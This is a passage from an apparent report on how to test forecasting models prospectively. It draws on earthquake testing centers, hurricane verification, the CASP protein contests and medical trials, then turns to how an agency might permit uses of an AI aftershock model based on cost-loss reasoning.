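Combining models can improve forecasts when there are enough data. GEAR1, a worldwide forecast, multiplies a smoothed map of past earthquakes by a map of deformation from GPS. Its modelers calibrated it on 1,085 earthquakes of magnitude 5.95 or more, and it still outperformed both of its components after 651 new ones.

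The hybrids' results are a reason for caution about QuakeGen's, though the cases differ. Zhu scored QuakeGen on mainshocks that the network had not trained on, whereas the hybrids' early gains came from the same earthquakes used to fit their parameters. But the gain of each of these hybrids turned into a loss even though it had only three new parameters, anyone could read its formula, and the modelers had applied a standard correction.

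### Eleven years of next-day forecasts

The RELM forecasts stayed the same for years at a time. CSEP's next test in California covered models that produced a new forecast every day, as an agency would need during an aftershock sequence. The University of Bristol announced the results in October 2026 in a release that appears in Environmental News Network's *New Forecasting Research Could Help Millions Living in Earthquake-prone Regions*. According to the release, the study covered 27 models, more than 50,000 forecasts and almost 600 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more, and provides the strongest evidence so far that models can "reliably describe patterns of earthquake activity over the following day".

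In 2025, Serafini and colleagues released a public database of forecasts from 25 models by nine research groups. Ten of the models are versions of ETAS, eight are alternatives to it and seven are combinations. The models differ mostly in how they treat background earthquakes and how they spread aftershocks over the map.

The release's use of "reliably" is justified for the locations of earthquakes but somewhat overstated for their number. *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* (Bayona, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) gave preliminary results for 24 of the models. Most forecast locations well but forecast too many earthquakes, especially in quiet periods. As described earlier, most models passed the number test only in its more tolerant form.

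HKJ also forecast too many earthquakes, probably because its parameters were fitted to decades when California was more active. The testing region had 83 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in the 1990s and only 40 from 2011 to 2020. Bayona and colleagues recommend regular updates to the aftershock parameters, which might correct this. The parameters that control the smoothing of the map seem more stable. If QuakeGen has a similar weakness, its totals may become less accurate while its maps remain good, so the agency should score the two separately.

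The ranking of models in the archive can also change with the situation. In the weeks after the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake, the STEP model consistently scored better than one version of ETAS. STEP adjusts its parameters for each aftershock sequence as new earthquakes occur, whereas that version of ETAS kept the values its modelers had fitted to earthquakes before 1985. The adjustment may well explain the difference, although a single sequence can't establish that. STEP's aftershock forecasts come from the Reasenberg–Jones model, which QuakeGen beat. So Reasenberg–Jones may be harder to beat when its parameters are updated during a sequence than when they stay fixed.

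In *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*, Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026) compared these older models with UCERF3-ETAS, a more advanced model that combines ETAS with a long-term model of California's faults. In the long-term model, a fault that has recently broken needs time to build up stress again. For each day they simulated 100,000 possible catalogs and checked the results against 17,655 earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more. The total number of earthquakes was generally consistent with the forecasts, particularly in large sequences such as El Mayor–Cucapah.

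UCERF3-ETAS did better than the 27 models in most periods, but its test was only pseudo-prospective, so some of its lead may come from hindsight.

Its failures are easier to interpret, because hindsight should have improved those results too. It performed poorly on swarms, which are clusters of earthquakes without one dominant mainshock. Its gain there fell to zero or below against models with a nonparametric component, which takes the shape of a cluster from the data instead of from a fixed formula such as the Omori–Utsu law. A neural network doesn't depend on such formulas either, so swarms are one case where it might outperform ETAS. However, QuakeGen's aftershock forecasts begin with a mainshock, and a test built around mainshocks would leave out most swarms.

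### Italy, Japan and New Zealand

The Italian experiment that began in August 2009 collected five-year and ten-year forecasts. *Adaptively Smoothed Seismicity Earthquake Forecasts for Italy* (2010) describes an entry that applied HKJ's method to Italian data. Kagan and Jackson had conjectured that smoothed maps based on longer catalogs are useful further into the future. The modelers therefore calculated two forecasts, using catalogs of different lengths. Scoring both on the same future earthquakes tests whether a longer but cruder catalog gives better forecasts than a short modern one. HKJ's success in California could not show this, because its data went back only to 1981.

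In Japan the test began in November 2009 with 91 forecasts, for periods from one day to three years. The magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake struck 16 months later. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that several versions of ETAS gave reliable forecasts of the sequence that followed. Strader and colleagues add that in the first Japanese results, models that update with recent earthquakes, such as ETAS, did better than smoothed maps that stay the same.

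In CSEP's tests, such models had a probability gain of between 100 and 1,000 over unchanging models during a major aftershock sequence, about what theory predicts. If a town normally has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a magnitude 5 earthquake nearby on a given day, the forecast might rise to between 1% and 10% during such a sequence. This result, which comes from a transparent model, is probably the most useful one for an agency that advises the public.

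New Zealand's center tested a longer-term kind of forecast. The model EEPAS, short for "Every Earthquake a Precursor According to Scale", is based on the observation that small earthquakes tend to become larger and more frequent in an area before a major one. It treats each earthquake as a possible sign of a bigger one later. The center used the test to identify which version of EEPAS had the most skill from 2009 to 2017. This is a modest result, because the best version of a model may still be worse than a different model, but the developers could not have chosen that version with the same confidence from old data.

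Researchers also reran twelve models on the earthquakes that struck Canterbury, New Zealand, from 2010 to 2012. Surprisingly, models based on the physics of stress did better than purely statistical ones over one-year periods. Earlier physics-based models had done badly on the 1992 Landers sequence in California. The improvement is encouraging, but both tests were retrospective, and the experience with hybrids suggests waiting for new earthquakes before believing it.

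### Few AI models have faced future earthquakes

None of the 25 models in the Californian database is a neural network. The networks that scored below ETAS on EarthquakeNPP, and those whose developers have since claimed to match or beat ETAS, have scores only from past earthquakes, so the best prospective records in seismology belong to models that people can read.

In November 2025 the British Geological Survey (BGS) announced several new AI models that forecast the location and number of aftershocks. *New research shows artificial intelligence earthquake tools forecast aftershock risk in seconds* (BGS, 2025) reports that researchers at BGS and the universities of Edinburgh and Padua trained the models on earthquakes from California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Greece. The main advantage BGS describes is speed, because current methods can take hours or days. Tests on past earthquakes can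 measure that speed, but they are much weaker evidence that the faster forecasts will be as accurate as the slower ones.

In 2023, Saad and colleagues described one of the few exceptions, a 30-week contest in China in which AI models had to forecast earthquakes in real time. The models could not have been trained on the outcomes, but the contest's length and format limit what a win can show.

Suppose that a qualifying earthquake occurs in half of all weeks and that each model answers yes or no for the coming week. Over 30 weeks, someone who guesses will be right 15 times on average and has a 5% chance of being right at least 20 times. A model with a true accuracy of 60% has only about a 29% chance of reaching 20, so it would usually fall short. But if 100 useless models enter, at least one is almost certain to reach 20. The earlier problem of the hundred useless models can therefore arise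 even in a fully prospective test, because the judges pick the winner after seeing the results. To check whether the winner has any skill, they would have to freeze it and run it for another 30 weeks.

A real-time model should also have to beat the simple rule of raising an alarm after every earthquake, and preferably ETAS too. The comparison should use the same weeks and allow the same errors in distance and magnitude.

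There are still too few examples to say how often an AI model that outperforms others on past earthquakes also does so in a prospective test. The hybrids' record is a reason for caution, though Alim's frozen test is slightly encouraging because the network avoided the enormous errors of the linear models. A prospective test of QuakeGen would add another example, which would make it worth running even if the agency never used the model.

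### Whether the tests have changed anything

CSEP's founders expected its tests to show which models were better and how to improve them, and eventually to produce much better forecasts of large earthquakes. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer admit that they see very little progress toward these goals so far. It can even be unclear whether anyone uses the results.

Their main example is UCERF3, the successor to UCERF2. It includes HKJ, the winner of the RELM test, but only as one option for background earthquakes. Most of the hazard in such models comes from large earthquakes on known faults, and as far as they know, CSEP has never influenced that part of the models. One obstacle is that CSEP cannot test forecasts of which fault will break.

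Schorlemmer also led CSEP's ten-year review in 2018, which was more optimistic and reported that the results were informing both hazard models and the forecasts that agencies issue. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a result can inform a model without changing much of it. On hazard models, though, the later account is more convincing because it identifies the part CSEP influenced and the larger part it did not. The review's examples include a pilot test of four generations of US hazard maps. The maps were consistent with later shaking in central and eastern states. In California, they were consistent with one measure of shaking but too high for another that tracks slower shaking. Testing forecasts of shaking is closer to what engineers need than counting earthquakes, but the review notes that only much longer tests would have enough statistical power to be conclusive.

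The second criticism is that the tests provide little evidence about the largest earthquakes. ETAS forecasts aftershocks well, but Schoenberg and Schorlemmer think most versions forecast the very largest events scarcely better than a model in which earthquakes occur at random at a constant rate. In simulations from 2003, ETAS could forecast only about 20% of the largest events. They also ask whether ETAS leads to any decisions that the simpler Reasenberg–Jones model would not.

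California's results support this criticism. HKJ's map has low rates on parts of the San Andreas fault because instruments have recorded few small earthquakes there since 1981. Trenches dug across the fault, GPS measurements and slip rates suggest that a large earthquake is much more likely than the map implies. UCERF2 uses that evidence, and it gave a higher probability than HKJ at the site of the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake, the largest of the decade. One earthquake isn't enough to show which approach is better, but it would be a mistake to replace a fault model with HKJ because it performed best in a test mostly of earthquakes near magnitude 5.

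Schoenberg and Schorlemmer nevertheless think CSEP is worthwhile, and from a statistical point of view they call it "a kind of gold standard". They argue that many wildfire forecasting models are not even well defined, and that the models most often used for epidemics are at least 50 years old and are rarely checked seriously for fit. They also think it naive to expect officials to act on new results at once, since careful findings have usually taken decades to change practice. A model may win a five-year test by luck, but strict prospective testing reduces this risk as far as possible. They see ETAS's continued good performance under such conditions as solid evidence of its value, after so many models that looked good only in retrospect.

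The strongest defense of CSEP, and the one that matters most to the agency, is that it stopped the hybrids from replacing HKJ based on gains that later disappeared. CSEP has not produced a way to forecast the next great earthquake, but without a prospective test, the published evidence would still favor the hybrids.

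## Prospective tests in weather, protein structure and medicine

Earthquake forecasts take so long to test because large earthquakes are rare and researchers must wait for the next one. Forecasts in other fields are easier to test in some ways. Hurricane forecasters find out within five days whether they were right. Biologists can compare a predicted protein shape with one that a laboratory has measured but not yet published. Doctors often see outcomes quickly too, but they treat the patients a model identifies as at risk, and the treatment may prevent the predicted illness.

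### How the National Hurricane Center scores forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours for each tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's center and its strongest sustained wind at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, staff reconstruct each storm's "best track" from all the available data and compare every forecast with it, according to the NHC's *Forecast Verification*. The track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions, and the intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds.

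The NHC's verification rules resemble CSEP's. If a storm changes suddenly and the NHC issues a special advisory, the original forecast still counts. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares models only on cases that all of them forecast, using only guidance that was ready in time for the official forecast. The main American weather model finishes its run about an hour after the official forecast is due, so the comparison uses the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position.

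The reference forecast is CLIPER5, a statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms but knows nothing about the surrounding atmosphere. If its average error is $e_b$ and a forecaster's is $e_f$, the forecaster's skill is

$$100\times\frac{e_b-e_f}{e_b}$$

In the Atlantic in 2025, the official two-day forecast was off by 99 kilometers on average and CLIPER5 by 353, so the official forecast's skill was 72%. CLIPER5's error also helps show whether a season's storms were easy to predict. In the eastern Pacific that year, the official three-day error was 32% below its average for the previous five years. CLIPER5's error was 12% below its average, so part of the improvement probably came from more predictable storms.

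The best track involves judgment, and the staff who draw it have seen the forecasts, which could bias them. Satellite and aircraft data limit this bias, and any that remains would more likely favor the official forecast than an outside model.

### DeepMind's model in two hurricane seasons

Traditional hurricane models solve equations for the motion and heat of the air. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones is instead a neural network trained on decades of global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. It uses data on a 28-kilometer grid, which specialists had considered far too coarse for forecasting a storm's strength. According to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026), how the model does so well at this resolution "remains an open research question", so it is opaque even to its developers.

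DeepMind published its main evidence in *Nature* in August 2026. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as other models' two-day forecasts. Those storms had ended before the model was finished, but it then ran live through most of the 2025 season, and the NHC collected its forecasts. The table gives the average errors from Cangialosi and colleagues, with track errors converted to kilometers. Each pair lists the official forecast's error first and DeepMind's second.

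| Time ahead | Atlantic track (km) | Pacific track (km) | Atlantic wind (knots) | Pacific wind (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 58 / 49 | 51 / 51 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 2 days | 91 / 77 | 76 / 72 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 3 days | 151 / 123 | 97 / 84 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 4 days | 211 / 207 | 144 / 105 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 5 days | 312 / 321 | 207 / 162 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

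DeepMind's track forecasts were better than the official ones at most times in both oceans. Its wind forecasts were about as good as the official ones in the Atlantic and worse in the Pacific.

These figures also allow a rough check of the claim in *Nature*. In the Atlantic, the European Centre's physics-based model had an average track error of 121 kilometers at two days, almost the same as DeepMind's at three, which supports the claimed one-day advantage. By day five the two models were equally accurate. In the Pacific, DeepMind's three-day track forecast was more accurate than the European model's forecast for a day and a half ahead. But the claimed advantage in intensity did not hold everywhere. At three days in the Pacific, one of the specialized hurricane models had an error of 12.0 knots, smaller than DeepMind's 12.9. The live season therefore confirmed most of the track results from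 past storms but only some of the intensity results.

The Atlantic comparison includes 170 one-day forecasts but only 59 five-day forecasts. These come from at most eleven named storms, because DeepMind's forecasts were not available for the first two. Forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts.

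*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) adds evidence from a second season, with figures up to 6 September 2026 from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC. DeepMind's track forecasts were again more accurate than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days, and its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. HCCA, the NHC's formula for combining models and correcting their biases, did best on intensity. Most of the storms in these figures must have been in the Pacific, because the Atlantic had only ten named storms in the whole season, one of which became a hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026).

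That hurricane, Isaias, struck Destin, Florida, in October. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, describes an analysis by HurriLab, a weather company. Three days before landfall, DeepMind predicted its timing to within a few hours, while the main physics-based ensembles (sets of forecasts from slightly different starting points) put landfall too far west and at least a day late. An error of a day can be dangerous for people planning an evacuation. One storm is weak evidence of average skill, but the result agrees with the two seasons' figures.

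The people scoring the forecasts are not wholly independent. Cangialosi, Martinez, Franklin and HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, co-authored DeepMind's *Nature* paper. This is less of a concern because the NHC's scoring rules are much older than the model and outsiders can recalculate the errors from NHC records.

The larger problem is that the official forecast is not independent of DeepMind's model. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), NHC operations chief Dan Brown says the center began using AI models in late June 2025 and in 2026 added DeepMind's to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models. A forecaster who has seen DeepMind's track may move the official one toward it, which narrows the gap between the two. Equal errors would therefore not show that people could have done as well without the model. The same problem would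 arise if the agency compared QuakeGen with seismologists who had seen its maps. The NHC could measure what the model adds more directly by recalculating its consensus aids without DeepMind, because the formulas can be rerun without it, whereas forecasters can't undo its influence on their judgment.

The average error also doesn't measure how consistent a model is from one forecast to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track error of any model, but its forecast jumped back and forth. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) quotes Franklin's opinion that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for stability, because officials can't repeatedly order and cancel an evacuation. Testers should score consistency too if it matters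 to users.

DeepMind's record does not carry over to other neural networks. Lowry calls the European Centre's AI model "absolutely atrocious" at forecasting intensity. It did worse than a simple forecast based on past storms, although its track forecasts had been excellent the year before. In August 2026 the Centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error by two-thirds in a test on 2025 storms. It was not yet known whether the correction would work on new storms.

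### Storms and heat beyond the training range

Forecasting two seasons well doesn't show how a network would handle a storm stronger than any in its training data. Researchers can test this without waiting for such a storm by removing strong storms from that data. Sun and colleagues did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained a version of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, without storms of Category 3 or above, then gave it the early stages of Category 5 storms, the strongest class. It could not forecast them accurately. But when they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network showed some skill with Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

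In 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models with the European Centre's main physics-based model on heat, cold and wind that broke local records. The AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and they did worse the further the weather went past the old record.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues argue in *Beyond the record* (2026) that this does not prove the networks can't extrapolate. Each of the three gave a single forecast, and a network trained to minimize squared error will predict roughly the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 20% chance of 42°C and an 80% chance of 37°C, the average is 38°C. Because of the forecaster's dilemma described earlier, a tester who looks only at days that reached 42°C will find this forecast four degrees too low, even though it minimizes the expected squared error.

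Their own test used four AI ensembles, which give a range of possible outcomes, and the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. They defined a record for each place and calendar month from the years 1979 to 2021 and scored forecasts for 2022, from two to ten days ahead. For heat, their main score counts only the part of a forecast above the old record $u$:

$$\int_u^\infty\left[F(z)-\mathbf 1\{x\le z\}\right]^2dz$$

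Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a temperature of $z$ or lower, $x$ is the temperature that occurred, and the last term is 1 if $x\le z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose the old record in the example is 40°C. On a day when 42°C occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance has a penalty of $2\times0.8^2=1.28$, and one who gave it no chance has a penalty of 2. On a day without a record, the first forecaster has a penalty of $2\times0.2^2=0.08$ for giving a record some chance, and the second has none. If the true chance is 20%, the average penalties are 0.32 and 0.40, so the forecaster who states the true risk does better on average.

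The AI ensembles predicted heat and cold records better than the physics-based ensemble at almost every forecast length, including records that beat the previous record by a wide margin. Their lead on heat grew with that margin, partly because the physics-based ensemble forecast extreme records too often. Their lead on wind shrank as the margin increased. Using a different data set as the truth could reverse the rankings of the older, single-forecast models, but the ensembles' advantage on heat largely remained.

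Other work on heat reaches a similar conclusion. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that between 39% and 45% of observed heat records lay above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. An ensemble that exaggerated heat would also do well on this measure, but the AI models had better proper scores too. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrates every model in the same way before scoring it. After that step, even the single-forecast AI models generally did better on record-breaking weather. Even if their raw forecasts were too mild, they contained the information needed to correct them.

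These results are compatible with Sun and colleagues' experiment. A record May temperature for Oslo can be ordinary for Madrid, and a network trained on global data has examples from Madrid. A local record therefore tests whether the network can apply what it learned in one place to another, which is easier than forecasting an event that appears nowhere in its data. For QuakeGen, the comparable difference would be between forecasting the first magnitude 7.5 earthquake on some fault and forecasting a magnitude 9.5 earthquake anywhere.

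*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, a DeepMind network, forecast the locations of strong cyclones better than the European physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but tended to underestimate their strongest winds. The study measured those winds on FGN's general weather maps, whereas WeatherNext Cyclones learned wind speeds from storm records, which probably explains why the NHC's comparison shows less underestimation. The study scored only the 41 of 53 storms that every model had reproduced often enough, and it included no cases in which a storm failed to form, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

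All of these studies of extremes used past weather, so they were at best pseudo-prospective.

### Hidden answers: the CASP experiments

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which laboratories can spend months or years measuring. A prediction of that shape can be tested prospectively even after the measurement is made, as long as the result is unpublished. Since 1994, a group founded by John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis has used the time between measurement and publication to run the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years.

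Laboratories tell the organizers about protein structures they have solved or expect to solve soon, and keep those structures private. The organizers publish only the amino acid sequence of each protein. Automatic programs have a few days to return a predicted shape, and teams of people usually have a few weeks. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structure without knowing who made each prediction. If a structure leaks before the deadline, the organizers can drop that protein from the test.

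The usual score, the global distance test, lays the predicted chain over the measured one and counts how much of it falls within four distances of the right position:

$$\text{GDT}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

$P_1$ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimeter), $P_2$ the percentage within 2, and so on. A prediction with 70%, 90%, 98% and 100% scores 89.5. Predictions that score above about 90 are roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

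In the 2020 round, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, far ahead of every other team. The result surprised the organizers so much that they wanted to rule out cheating, *Science* reported. Andrei Lupas, a biologist in Tübingen, had spent ten years trying to work out the structure of one protein from his X-ray data. AlphaFold's prediction fitted those data and allowed his group to solve the structure in about half an hour. DeepMind couldn't have obtained the answer from anyone, because nobody had it. Few people could explain how the network had found the structure, but the blind test made its accuracy hard to dispute.

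Passing the 2020 test on single proteins did not guarantee success on related problems. By the 2024 round, the assessors considered the folding of single protein domains (compact units of a chain) largely solved, but predicting how several proteins fit together was still much harder, especially for antibodies attached to their targets. Predictions for RNA were poor when no similar structure was known, and human experts still did better there than automatic deep-learning methods.

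Hidden answers protect against leakage almost as well as future ones, provided that the modelers can't see them and the training data don't contain them. CASP can score dozens of targets in one summer, but it depends on many people keeping the answers secret, whereas nobody can leak the outcome of a future earthquake. Hidden answers also work particularly well for proteins because the way a sequence folds doesn't change from one decade to the next. Earthquake activity can change, so testing a model on a hidden record of past earthquakes would not show whether its forecasts would hold up after a later change.

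Seismologists rarely have unpublished data to test a forecast against, because networks report earthquakes within minutes. Some seafloor seismometers might be a useful exception, since they store their recordings until a ship collects them months later. After an offshore mainshock, the agency could ask Zhu for QuakeGen's map of small aftershocks before anyone has seen those recordings. The larger aftershocks would already be public, so this could test only the map's fine detail, but it would not require waiting for another mainshock.

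### Silent running and randomized trials in medicine

Hospitals can test a model prospectively in a silent trial. The model receives live data from current patients and records its forecasts, but doctors and nurses do not see them. The hospital later compares the forecasts with what happened. This reveals problems that old data may hide, such as test results that arrive too late to use, without changing the patients' care.

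Testing also shows whether a model works in a new hospital. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-record software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was opaque because Epic kept it secret, not because it was complicated, so hospitals had to rely on the company's reported AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

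Such a model can score too well if a test includes forecasts made late. In a later Michigan study, published in 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues found an AUC of 0.87 for the Epic model when they counted forecasts from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only forecasts from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the model performed close to chance. It may have been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered. Such leakage can occur even in live data, so a silent trial should count only warnings that come early enough to give the doctor new information.

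A model that predicts accurately in a silent trial, where doctors don't see its output, may still fail to help patients once doctors use it. They may ignore its warnings, have no treatment to offer, or spend time on false alarms when other patients need them. Testing whether the model helps requires a randomized trial, which assigns patients at random to care with or without it.

The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested an AI system prospectively in breast-cancer screening and published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and only those with the highest score went to two radiologists. One radiologist read the rest, with the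 system's marks on suspicious areas. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening and the next one.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand that the AI group's rate could be at most 20% higher, and the upper limit of 1.18 met that requirement. The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1. Although the trial included 105,000 women, there were only 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. A similar shortage of events slows earthquake tests. AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%, so only about one mammogram in eight got a second reading. A silent trial couldn't have shown that radiologists would work safely with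 so few second readings.

A silent trial should come before a randomized trial. It is inexpensive and can stop a bad model before it reaches patients, as one might have done at hospitals that bought Epic's model. A randomized trial tests the model, the people using it and the treatment together, so if it fails, the cause may be unclear unless a silent trial has already shown that the forecasts were good.

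### When a correct warning looks false

Once doctors act on a model's warnings, its accuracy becomes harder to measure, because the more effective the treatment is, the more the model appears to have overstated the risk. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients and correctly gives each a 30% chance of a dangerous complication under ordinary care. Without a warning, about 300 would have it. If the warning leads to a treatment that halves the risk, only about 150 will, and the model's forecasts will look twice as high as they should have been.

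Automatic retraining can make this dangerous. A new version of the model trained on these records would estimate such patients' risk at 15% and might stop flagging them. Doctors would then stop giving the extra treatment, and the risk would return to 30%. This is the same mistake as with the asthma patients who seemed safe from pneumonia, except that here the model's own success produced the misleading data.

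A forecast can also make itself come true. If a model predicts that an unconscious patient will almost certainly not recover, doctors may withdraw life support, and the forecast will count as correct when the patient dies. Good calibration after deployment is then no evidence that the forecasts were right.

A randomized trial avoids both problems by keeping a group whose doctors receive no warnings. In 2024, Lin and colleagues reported such a trial in *Nature Medicine*, with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients in Taiwan. A neural network read electrocardiograms and warned doctors in one group about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in that group died, compared with 4.3% in the other. Among patients the network rated high-risk, the death rate was about 31% lower with warnings. If the network had been checked only on patients whose doctors were warned, it would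 have seemed to exaggerate their risk. The network also scored patients in the other group, whose outcomes show what happens without warnings, so they are the right patients for checking its calibration.

After a successful trial, a hospital can't easily keep a control group without warnings, because that would deny those patients a benefit. It can still record which patients received extra treatment and estimate what their risk would have been without it, but that estimate depends on knowing why doctors treated some patients and not others.

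Hurricanes and earthquakes are simpler in this respect, since an evacuation does not change a storm's path and an inspection does not prevent an aftershock. The agency can publish QuakeGen's forecasts and keep scoring them against the earthquake catalog. It would have the doctors' problem only if it judged the forecasts by injuries. If it evacuated a damaged building because of a forecast, and an aftershock then brought the empty building down, the catalog would show that the warning was right, but the casualty figures would be the same as if there had been no danger.

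## Deciding what a passed test permits

Suppose the version of QuakeGen that Zhu froze in January 2027 has finished its test on 80 new mainshocks. Its maps were better than those of ETAS, but it forecast about 30% too many aftershocks. The agency now has to decide which uses of the forecasts to permit, and this result supports some much better than others.

### A written permission

The agency could record its decision in a short document that limits each use to what the test covered. With some invented details, it might read like this:

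| Term | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The frozen network of January 2027 | Nobody has tested later ones |
| Inputs | The agreed catalog, 1.6 hours after the mainshock | The test used the same data |
| Region | The western Pacific | Most of the 80 mainshocks struck there |
| Event size | Mainshocks of magnitude 6.0 to 7.6 | The test included no larger ones |
| Time horizon | Three hours to seven days | The 30-day maps were no better than those of ETAS |
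| Use | Deciding where inspectors go first | The maps passed, but the totals were too high |
| Suspension | A new version, a change in the catalog, an input outside the training range or a failed calibration check | The record may no longer apply |

Agencies already restrict ordinary models in this way. Mizrahi and colleagues report in *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* (2024) that Italy's forecasting system leaves out the area around Mount Etna, because moving magma causes earthquakes there that its models don't capture well. For the same reason, the USGS does not issue automatic aftershock forecasts in Hawaii.

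### When a probability justifies a precaution

The table permits QuakeGen to guide inspectors but not to decide whether a building should close. Closing a building depends on the size of the probability, and the usual guide is the cost-loss rule. Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011) explain it in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, the report of ICEF, the commission that advised Italy after the L'Aquila earthquake. Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$ if an earthquake struck. If the probability of the earthquake is $P$, doing nothing costs $PL$ on average, so the precaution is worthwhile when

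$$P>\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a damaging earthquake in the coming week. Closing a fragile museum for the week would cost €50,000 and prevent a loss of €10 million if the earthquake happened, a cost-to-loss ratio of 0.005. The expected saving is €10,000, which is less than the cost, so the museum should stay open. Moving the fire engines out of an old garage would cost €5,000 and prevent the same loss, a ratio of 0.0005. The expected saving is also €10,000, which is twice the cost, so the engines should move.

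On average, 999 of every 1,000 such moves will prove unnecessary, and residents may come to see them as false alarms. Jordan and colleagues count lost credibility among the losses that are hard to express in money, along with human lives and historic buildings. Azarbakht and Douglas (2022) note in *Decision support system for community earthquake drills* that the daily probability of a severe earthquake is often below 1%, even in a crisis. The rule therefore mostly favors cheap measures such as drills.

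The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If a model stated a tenth of the true probability everywhere, it would still rank places and weeks correctly, but it would give the town a chance of 1 in 10,000, and the engines would stay in the garage. If it stated ten times the true probability, the museum would close unnecessarily. A correct ranking is enough when the agency only needs to decide where to send 20 inspectors who will go out anyway. QuakeGen's excess of 30% would lead to the wrong decision only when its stated probability was between 1 and 1.3 times $C/L$, if the error was the same everywhere.

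*Comparative evaluation of earthquake forecasting models* (2024) divides the scores of five Italian models into a part for calibration and a part for discrimination, which is how well a model distinguishes dangerous places and times from safer ones. Rescaling the forecasts can fix poor calibration but not poor discrimination. The rescaled model would be a new version, though, so the agency would have to check it on new earthquakes.

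Changing an input can also move a probability across the threshold. After the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of 2019, UCERF3-ETAS treated the mainshock as a single point and gave a 0.65% chance that it would trigger an earthquake on the nearby Garlock fault. According to Cal OES's *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council Meeting Presentation Aftershock and Foreshock Probabilities*, the chance rose to between 1.7% and 5.1% when the modelers used the full length of the broken fault. Someone with a cost-loss ratio of 1% should have switched from waiting to acting after that change.

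Choosing the threshold by its statistical score would be a mistake. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy*, Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues (2023) turned the Italian system's probabilities into alarms and found that a threshold of about 3.8% scored best on a common measure of accuracy, which counts a missed earthquake and a false alarm as equally bad. A fire chief who waited for 3.8% would pass up every worthwhile move at probabilities between 0.05% and 3.8%. Spassiani and colleagues rightly say that scientists should not choose the threshold, because the choice depends on social and political considerations.

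### L'Aquila, 2009

Small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila, in central Italy, in January 2009. A local laboratory technician named Giuliani began issuing predictions based on measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground. At least two of these predictions, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms. Jordan and colleagues found no evidence that he gave the authorities a valid prediction of the earthquake that followed.

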